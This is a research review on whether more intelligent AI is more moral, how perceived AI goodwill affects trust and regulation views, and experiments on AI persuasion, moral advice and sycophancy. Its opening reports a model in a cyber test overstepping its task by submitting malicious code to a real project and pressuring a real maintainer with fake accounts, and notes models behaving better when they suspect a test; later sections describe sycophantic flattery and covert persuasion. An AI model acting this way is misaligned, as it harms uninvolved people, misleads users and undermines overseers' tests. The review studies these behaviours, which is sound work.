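An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about how advanced AI behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such systems, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had no part in the test, to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model, tested without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

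During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. This could have been an honest mistake, so *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation without internet access. On long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

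With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

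This looks like moral competence without moral motivation, and it is a good reason not to infer a model's conduct from its answers to moral questions. But the model may not have weighed the harm and then chosen to ignore it. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", wrongly concluding that its approach was acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

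The researchers suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without knowing more about the training. Their results do not show that capability makes models behave worse, since Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in this experiment. By contrast, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models did.

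### Why safety training confounds the comparison

Even if more capable models behaved better on the whole, intelligence might not be the cause. The companies that build the most capable models also train them to be helpful and harmless, and can spend more on that training. A comparison between a large model and a small one would therefore reflect differences in the amount of safety training as well as in intelligence.

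Takemoto tried to address part of this problem by allowing for differences between model families and testing whether release date mattered. It made no difference once he accounted for size. If improvements in safety methods had caused the closer agreement, newer models should have agreed more closely than older ones of the same size. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for an improvement to appear. Wherever he could, Takemoto also chose models trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, because models without such training often gave unusable answers. The study therefore cannot show the effect of size alone. Kirgis also could not tell which stage of training had caused the differences in his study.

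Tests can also make intelligent models look better behaved than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test. Models that notice this generally do not attack. A more intelligent model should be better at recognising tests, so its results could improve even if its behaviour outside them stayed the same.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by training models of several sizes on the same data and giving them all the same mildly harmful goal. If intelligence brings benevolence, the larger models should be more likely to abandon that goal without further training. Under the orthogonality thesis, they could instead keep it and pursue it more skilfully. This experiment would not completely isolate the effect of intelligence, because larger models also absorb more of the moral views in their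 human-written training data. A superintelligence that learned mainly from its own experience might not pick up those views at all.

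## Evidence on trust in AI and support for regulation

Since intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, people who assume that it does may trust AI too much and see too little need to regulate it. The concern is that people who think an AI is moral will trust it more and therefore conclude that it needs less regulation. Experiments support the link from perceived morality to trust fairly well, but the evidence that trust leads people to want less regulation is mainly one correlation. No published study appears to have tested the whole chain.

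### From seeing AI as moral to trusting it

Most people talk as if they can trust an AI. In a study cited in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, because trust depends on the other party's goodwill and an AI has none.

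Their review separates performance trust, the belief that a system works reliably, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. This is close to the distinction that Mayer and colleagues drew between ability on one side and benevolence and integrity on the other. The most relevant study in the review, by Scott Claessens and Jim Everett (2026), covered 20 AI systems. People trusted a system more if they thought it performed well, and also if they thought it was moral. The review does not report how strong either relationship was, but their relative strength varied by system, with performance the better indicator of trust in Google Maps and morality the better indicator for autonomous killer drones.

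That difference is reasonable, because a navigation app could do little harm even if it were immoral, while a drone with perfect aim could do great harm if it chose the wrong targets. If moral trust counts for more in dangerous systems, then wrongly inferring that an AI is moral because it is intelligent would raise trust most where a mistake would do the most harm.

However, a correlation between perceived morality and trust is partly built into the questionnaires. One widely used trust scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" and combines the answers into a single score. Anyone who thinks an AI has integrity will score higher on that scale, even if they would not depend on it for anything.

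Experiments avoid this problem when they vary an AI's apparent goodwill and measure how people behave. The best example is Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game, in which participants sent more money to a well-meaning AI than to a self-interested one. Prisse (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied five characteristics of AI companies: benevolence, transparency, reliability, data quality, and standards and guidelines. Transparency and benevolence had the largest effects on trust. However, Prisse measured trust in the companies, and a well-meaning company could still build an AI without good intentions.

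There is good evidence that perceived goodwill increases trust, but people do not extend that trust to every use of AI. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world, almost half of whom were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI in health care more than generative AI or AI that manages staff. In an experiment, 1,491 Americans trusted advances in AI less than other scientific advances (Angrisani, 2025, *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*). The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships, where one might expect an AI's character to matter a great deal.

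### What makes a use of AI acceptable

People also make moral judgements about what humans do with AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 100 such actions and showed each of 589 Americans 12 of them at random. Participants said whether each action was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

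The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 actions, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Some of this may only reflect people answering consistently, because someone who dislikes an action may tick every bad quality on the list. As a stricter check, the researchers averaged the opinions of people who found each action acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, so that neither side's attitude could dominate. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation.

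Accountability mattered mainly when organisations used AI. The model predicted that an organisation's use of AI would be about one point less acceptable if everyone, rather than no one, thought it reduced accountability, with the other four qualities unchanged. For personal uses, the difference was 0.11 points and could have been due to chance. People seem to want someone to be answerable when a company or government uses AI, and a kinder AI probably would not satisfy them.

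None of the five qualities describes the AI's own motives. For example, the action that most participants called dishonest was a company deliberately giving an AI false training data, which is dishonesty by the company, not the AI. The study therefore shows that moral concerns strongly predict whether people accept AI, but it doesn't show that believing AI is benevolent predicts acceptance. The study also included no questions about regulation, and a person may find a romance with a robot unacceptable without wanting the government to forbid it.

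On average, American participants approved of thanking an AI, but also of keeping control over it. They rated it fairly acceptable (5.24) for an organisation to shut down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to go on existing. Deleting a personal AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75.

### Support for banning smarter-than-human AI

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 3,500 US adults. The survey had three waves, with 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 between May and July 2023. In the last wave, 62.9% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64.4% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train such systems.

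In the same wave, 71.0% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but only 48.9% said that development was too fast, so some people evidently supported a slowdown without thinking the pace was too fast. They may have wanted to be cautious, or they may have had no firm view and simply agreed with the statement. Either way, the 62.9% figure is probably a better measure of how people react to the idea of a ban than of how many would insist on one.

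The survey also measured how much of a mind people see in AI. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 100, and their average ratings rose between 2021 and 2023:

| Does AI have this ability? | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 |

People also felt more threatened by AI over the same period. The share who agreed that AI may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. The survey questioned different people in each wave, so it cannot show whether the same individuals who came to see more of a mind in AI also came to fear it. But Americans as a whole saw more rationality and more feeling in AI in 2023, and they were also more worried about it.

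The AIMS survey asked questions that come close to the distinction between moral competence and moral motivation. Respondents rated the capacity of large language models to understand human values at 41.7, to uphold those values at 42.2, and to seek power at 44.1. They therefore saw little difference between the models' capacities to understand and to uphold human values, whereas Myers and Everett's participants expected a smarter AI to gain more in competence than in motivation. However, the AIMS respondents were rating the models of 2023, not imagining more intelligent ones.

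Anthis and colleagues also found many differences in opinion by age, gender and how often people interacted with AI. These differences do not show whether people who expected AI to mean well were less likely to support a ban. The survey is meant to continue, but these figures come from the months after ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have changed since.

### From trust in AI to support for deregulation

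Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett provide the closest evidence on whether trust reduces support for regulation. They summarise four studies from the United States, Britain and Australia in the programme of a social psychology conference, EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). In the first study, which had 913 participants, people who trusted AI more were more likely to endorse deregulating it. We would expect this if the complacency argument were right, but the summary does not include how strong the relationship was.

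Trust was only one predictor of support for deregulation. People also favoured it more if they felt threatened by other groups, believed that their own group was exceptional and that others failed to recognise this, or preferred some groups to dominate others. So someone could think AI is quite dangerous and still want fewer rules, for fear that a rival country would develop it first.

The other three studies tested the effect of that fear. Among 762 people, reading about a rival's AI development increased feelings of threat but not stated support for deregulation. In the last study, with 595 people, similar messages made participants more willing to tolerate a government's decision to revoke regulations and affected how they judged the leader. People's willingness to tolerate deregulation can therefore change even when their stated support for it does not, and a study of complacency that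 measured only stated support for AI regulation could miss this effect.

These experiments varied the threat from rivals, not trust in AI. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* (Hurst and Sintov, 2022) came closer to varying trust, in four studies of self-driving cars with 3,937 Americans. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people attribute integrity to a manufacturer or a regulator but not to a machine, since a washing machine may break down but will not deceive its owner. Hurst and Sintov thought self-driving cars might be different because passengers depend on them to make decisions and might expect them to "do the right thing".

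In one experiment, 938 people read messages that described either a self-driving car's technology or its manufacturer as high or low in integrity, and as high or low in competence. Messages that raised the perceived integrity of the technology made people more willing to use self-driving cars and more supportive of policies that favour them. This is good evidence that a machine's apparent character can affect views on policy. Because the experiment compared high integrity with low, some of the difference could have come from the low-integrity messages turning people against the cars.

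People can also support self-driving cars without wanting them deregulated. In the first of the four studies, the policy questions covered matters such as whether companies should be able to sell the cars in the United States. A person could say yes and still want strict safety tests before any car went on sale. The researchers also told participants directly about the car's integrity, so the experiment does not show that people would infer it from the car's intelligence.

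### Why people can trust AI and want it regulated

Trust often depends on regulation. Most airline passengers know nothing about the condition of the aircraft they board, but they know that inspectors check it. Many would say they trust the airline, and would also be alarmed if the government planned to abolish the inspections. People who say they trust an AI product may likewise assume that somebody has tested it. Everett and colleagues mention trust in government regulation as a possible reason why people in some countries trust AI more than people elsewhere.

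A rating of how ethical an AI is can include a judgement about the rules around it. *The context of AI transformation* counts responsibility as one of five parts of an AI tool's perceived ethicality, and defines it as having a party who is accountable for the system and its results. So a law that made companies liable for their AI could lead people to see the AI as more ethical. Their belief that the AI is ethical would then be a result of regulation, so it would not be a reason to go without regulation.

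People can also want to restrict an AI they think is harmless in itself, because they fear for their jobs or distrust the company that controls it. In the AIMS survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, yet 62.9% supported banning AI smarter than humans, so some respondents probably held both views.

A few people may support a ban for the AI's sake. More people in that wave supported banning the development of sentient AI (69.5%) than banning smarter-than-human AI. Also, 67.9% thought that if a language model became able to suffer, people would have to avoid causing it unnecessary suffering. Not creating such a system is one way to avoid that, so support for a ban is not always a sign of fear.

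*The "trust paradox" of AI* (Dolan, 2023) reports research in which people often supported using AI more than they trusted it, particularly for police surveillance. They were more supportive if they thought it was effective or feared missing out. A government could therefore win support for AI without persuading people that it is trustworthy or kind.

### How other factors could produce the correlations

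Veitch and colleagues' finding that people who trust AI tend to favour deregulation does not establish that trust is the cause. An omitted variable, meaning something that affects both but that the analysis leaves out, could make them rise and fall together. Enthusiasm for technology is an obvious candidate. Suppose that it has a correlation of 0.5 with trust in AI and 0.4 with support for deregulation, and that trust itself has no effect on views about regulation. Trust and support for deregulation would still be correlated:

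0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

This correlation would disappear among people who are equally enthusiastic about technology, but a researcher who did not measure enthusiasm might conclude that trust makes people complacent.

Politics could work in the same way. In four studies with 1,752 participants in the United States and Germany, also included in the EASP programme, Tobias Wingen and colleagues found that people trust a language model more when its apparent ideology resembles their own. In one of the studies, the researchers assigned the model's supposed ideology at random, so the similarity must have caused the difference in trust. A conservative who opposes most business regulation and uses a chatbot with a conservative reputation could therefore both trust AI and oppose regulating it, without either attitude causing the other.

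An omitted variable such as general trustfulness could hide an effect of trust in AI on support for regulation. People who readily trust other humans also tend to trust automated technology, with a correlation of about 0.45 in an English sample that Everett and colleagues cite. Trusting people may also have more faith in regulators, and so be more willing to give them power over AI. If trust in AI did reduce support for regulation, general trustfulness could cancel some of the reduction, and a survey that didn't control for it might find no relationship.

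People's views on regulation could also affect how much they trust AI. Everett and colleagues point out that people often reason to defend a conclusion they already hold. Someone who opposes regulation because it would hurt their business has a motive to believe that AI is trustworthy. The link between perceived morality and trust in surveys has the same problem, since people who already rely on an AI may prefer to think it is moral.

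### An experiment that would test the complacency argument

Myers and Everett warn that people who expect a smarter AI to be more moral may become complacent about its dangers. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis about attitudes and behaviour. *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, Everett's public record of the data, lists trust and perceived danger as the measured effects, not support for any policy. Even the ratings of danger did not consistently fall when the AI became more intelligent.

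The assumption that smarter AI is more moral could be reducing public support for a ban even though that support is high. Without the assumption, for example, support might be 70% instead of 63%. To find out, researchers would have to change people's belief in a link between intelligence and morality and then measure what they want governments to do.

Researchers could randomly assign participants to read a short argument either that intelligence tends to bring good values, as Aaronson argues, or that it can serve any goal, as Bostrom argues. Each participant would then read about an AI that was either as intelligent as an average human or far more intelligent. The description would leave out who built the AI and how they trained it.

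Participants would next say how strongly they supported particular measures, such as compulsory safety tests, licences for developers, a pause and a ban. Veitch and colleagues found that consent can change when stated support does not, so the researchers should also ask whether participants would accept a government's decision to drop each measure. A real choice, such as whether to give part of their payment to a campaign for regulation, would show whether participants act on their answers.

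It would not be enough to find that people who read Bostrom's argument wanted more regulation. The argument is frightening, and might increase support for regulating any AI. The complacency hypothesis makes a more specific prediction, which is that greater intelligence will add less to the demand for regulation among people who think that intelligence brings good values. Suppose that average support for regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, came out like this:

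| Argument read | Human-level AI | Far more intelligent AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve any goal | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Intelligence tends to bring good values | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

The complacency effect would be the difference between the two increases:

1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6

If the increases were the same, the belief would not have changed how people responded to greater intelligence, even if one argument had made everybody more worried.

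The experiment would have to be large, because a short text may change people's beliefs only slightly and the effect would probably shrink at each further step. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two increases, the researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total. That is nearly as many as took part in all nine of Myers and Everett's studies combined.

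To measure the steps in between, the researchers should also ask participants how much the AI would know about right and wrong, how much it would care, how much harm it could do, and how much they trust its performance and its motives. If the argument for good values raised the ratings of how much the AI would care but didn't change views on regulation, the effect would have been lost at some step after the moral judgement. If the argument did not raise those ratings, the experiment would have failed to change the belief, and its results could not count against the hypothesis.

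## Experiments on persuasion, moral advice and flattery by AI

An AI can change people's minds because they think it means well, or because it argues well. The intelligence-morality inference, that smarter AI is kinder, makes people easier to manipulate only if perceived goodwill makes an AI more persuasive. People who make this inference would then become less wary as AI improved. If persuasion depends only on the arguments, a capable AI could manipulate even people who think it has no goodwill.

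Researchers can isolate the effect of people's beliefs about an AI's motives by changing those beliefs while keeping the AI the same. In such experiments, suspicion has made people harder to persuade. There is much less evidence that believing in an AI's goodwill makes people easier to persuade than they would otherwise be.

### Telling people what an AI wants

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants each talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives.

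Most people given the caring description (88%) or the neutral one (79%) believed it, but only 44% of those given the malicious one did. All three groups used the same software, yet those told that the chatbot cared rated its advice higher. The researchers suggest that people may try to see the good in AI, as they do in one another. But participants had also used the chatbot for half an hour, and its harmless behavior gave them a reason to reject the malicious description.

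Half of each group used GPT-3, an advanced language model at the time, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The descriptions had a larger effect on people using GPT-3. The belief that the chatbot was caring was partly self-fulfilling, because users who held it wrote more positively and the chatbot's replies became more positive in turn.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 was far less capable than today's chatbots, and the researchers measured ratings and the tone of the conversations, not whether anyone followed the advice. More recent experiments have measured persuasion directly.

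DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

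Without any warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86:

reduction in persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

Another group read that ChatGPT had biases that favoured neither side and that AI companies try to correct. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than this message did, so participants seem to have cared which side ChatGPT favoured, not just whether it might be wrong.

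People who had read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, so suspicion seems to have made them resist the chatbot's arguments rather than ignore them. Because ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus, the warning left more people with their original misconception.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to be manipulative. Participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view on a political question.

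The warning cut the change in their views by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. Their trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could have been chance. People can become much harder to persuade without trusting AI any less, and a survey of trust would not detect the change.

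The warning mentioned mistakes as well as motives, so suspicion about motives may explain only part of its effect. In both experiments, the suspicion was largely about the people behind the AI. A person could believe that a chatbot has no ill will of its own and still worry that someone has told it to mislead them.

Both experiments also made the AI seem less well-meaning rather than more. If most people already assume a chatbot means well, persuading them that a smarter one is kinder might add little to its influence.

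### What makes AI persuasive

AI can be very persuasive even when people have no reason to think it kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Leading AI models changed people's views more than ordinary people, professional canvassers or elite debaters did. They shifted views 4.6 points more than the debaters, who included four world champions.

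The unrestricted AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a human, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, AI had no reliable advantage over humans.

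Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, though some may have guessed from the speed of the replies. The restrictions lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, and ratings of how well they felt understood by about 7 points. Some of the lost persuasiveness could therefore have come from the AI seeming less warm, but the ratings of argument and information fell more. The researchers did not vary the AI's apparent goodwill separately, so they could not measure its effect.

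Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. An AI could therefore mislead people without first convincing them that it was kind.

Kindness might matter more when an AI asks for help. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who were persuaded may have rated everything about their partner more highly (a halo effect).

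Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant that someone uses every week might have more influence than a stranger in a single conversation. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). During the first four weeks, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

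The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The others kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

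One open conversation moved support for the policy by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations for covert argument, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group. But adjusting for this raised the estimated effect only to 0.068. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuasion seems to have required a lot of argument.

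Trust in the chatbot might still have made the covert arguments more persuasive. They moved people who had trusted it beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who had not by 0.021. This difference could easily have been due to chance, and an experiment with such a small overall effect was unlikely to show whether trust mattered.

The open conversation changed many minds even though people recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were much more likely to think this than people who had chatted with it about autumn (a difference of 1.55 standard deviations). Similarly, Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved the effect of persuasion but did not remove it. An AI can therefore persuade people without hiding its purpose, though hiding it may help.

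### Moral advice

People might rely more on an adviser's goodwill when they ask for moral advice, because they often can't check the answer against facts. One experiment tested how people rate an AI's moral explanations when they don't know who wrote them.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 286 Americans read ten pairs of short passages about whether an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a university student wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best of the students' passages.

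For each pair, participants chose which passage or writer was better in various respects, or said that they had no preference. In the table, a score of +10 would mean that someone always preferred GPT-4, and −10 that they always preferred the student:

| Quality | Average preference for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
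| A better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | 0.10 |

GPT-4's passages were rated highest for intelligence and rationality but had no reliable lead on compassion. This resembles Myers and Everett's finding that people expect intelligence to improve moral competence more than moral motivation. But only seven participants suspected that an AI had written any of the passages, so the ratings cannot reflect what people believe about AI.

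When the researchers asked about AI directly, the same participants doubted that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, and they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at only 2.38 out of 5. A person can prefer a well-written paragraph to a student's answer and still doubt that its author has good moral judgement. People's stated doubts about AI may therefore not stop them from finding its moral reasoning convincing.

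Some research suggests that AI moral advice changes people's judgements. The *Moral Turing Test* paper cites an experiment in which advice from a language model influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change people's moral views. Its title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests that this influence has limits.

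People who think chatbots are intelligent also tend to think they are moral. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 20, for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Participants imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT about dilemmas involving relationships, religion or abortion. Those who rated the chatbot's intelligence one standard deviation higher rated its morality about 0.2 standard deviations higher, with their other ratings held constant.

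Perceived intelligence was not reliably linked to perceived agency, defined here as acting on one's own intentions. This is some evidence against the idea that people see smarter AI as more moral only because they see it as more of an agent. However, Liew and colleagues defined morality largely as the ability to tell right from wrong, which is closer to moral competence than to moral motivation. The link between perceived intelligence and perceived morality is also a correlation, and some people may rate chatbots highly on everything. The survey did not test whether anyone would follow the advice.

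### Flattery

Flattery can make an AI seem moral without making it seem more intelligent. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Most of these models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

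In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot approved rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Two experiments with imaginary conflicts, involving another 1,605 people, had larger effects in the same directions.

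Participants' moral trust in the approving chatbot was nevertheless 9% higher and their trust in its performance 8% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list truthfulness, integrity and goodwill among the qualities that make up moral trust.

Participants attributed better character to a chatbot that had made them less inclined to apologise. Their trust resulted from the flattery, but the experiment does not show that this trust also contributed to the chatbot's influence. Trust could still do harm later if it brought people back for more flattery.

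Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is also unclear how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. People may trust a chatbot less when it criticises them because the criticism hurts.

### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

One of the experiments with imaginary conflicts comes close to testing whether goodwill matters. All 801 participants read advice written by an AI, but Cheng and colleagues told half of them that a person had written it. That half rated their moral trust in the adviser about 1.1 points higher. But the supposed source did not reliably change how much flattery affected participants' view of the conflict or their willingness to repair it.

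If perceived goodwill were an important cause of influence, the supposed human should have been more influential. Perhaps people thought the AI less kind but more objective, and the two beliefs cancelled out. Flattery did have a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Some also described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest, although it was only repeating their own view. Believing that an AI has nothing to gain could therefore make people easier to influence, even if they don't think it cares about them.

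Cheng and colleagues cite another 2026 article whose title gives a similar result, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked where labels did not because it gave people a reason to ask about the message's purpose, while a label only tells them that AI wrote it.

None of these experiments tested whether describing the same AI as more or less intelligent changed its influence. Even if people were more influenced by an AI described as more intelligent, they might be deferring to its greater knowledge. To show that people were also inferring better morals from greater intelligence, researchers would have to vary the AI's apparent motives as well, and find that intelligence increased its influence partly by making it seem better intentioned.

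### People who confide in AI

Goodwill may matter more in a long relationship than in the short conversations most of these experiments used. Many young people already confide in AI. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

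Velez and colleagues' experiment lasted about three months, but they paid people to use the chatbot for everyday tasks, so it did not test how much influence an AI has over someone who has confided in it for months.
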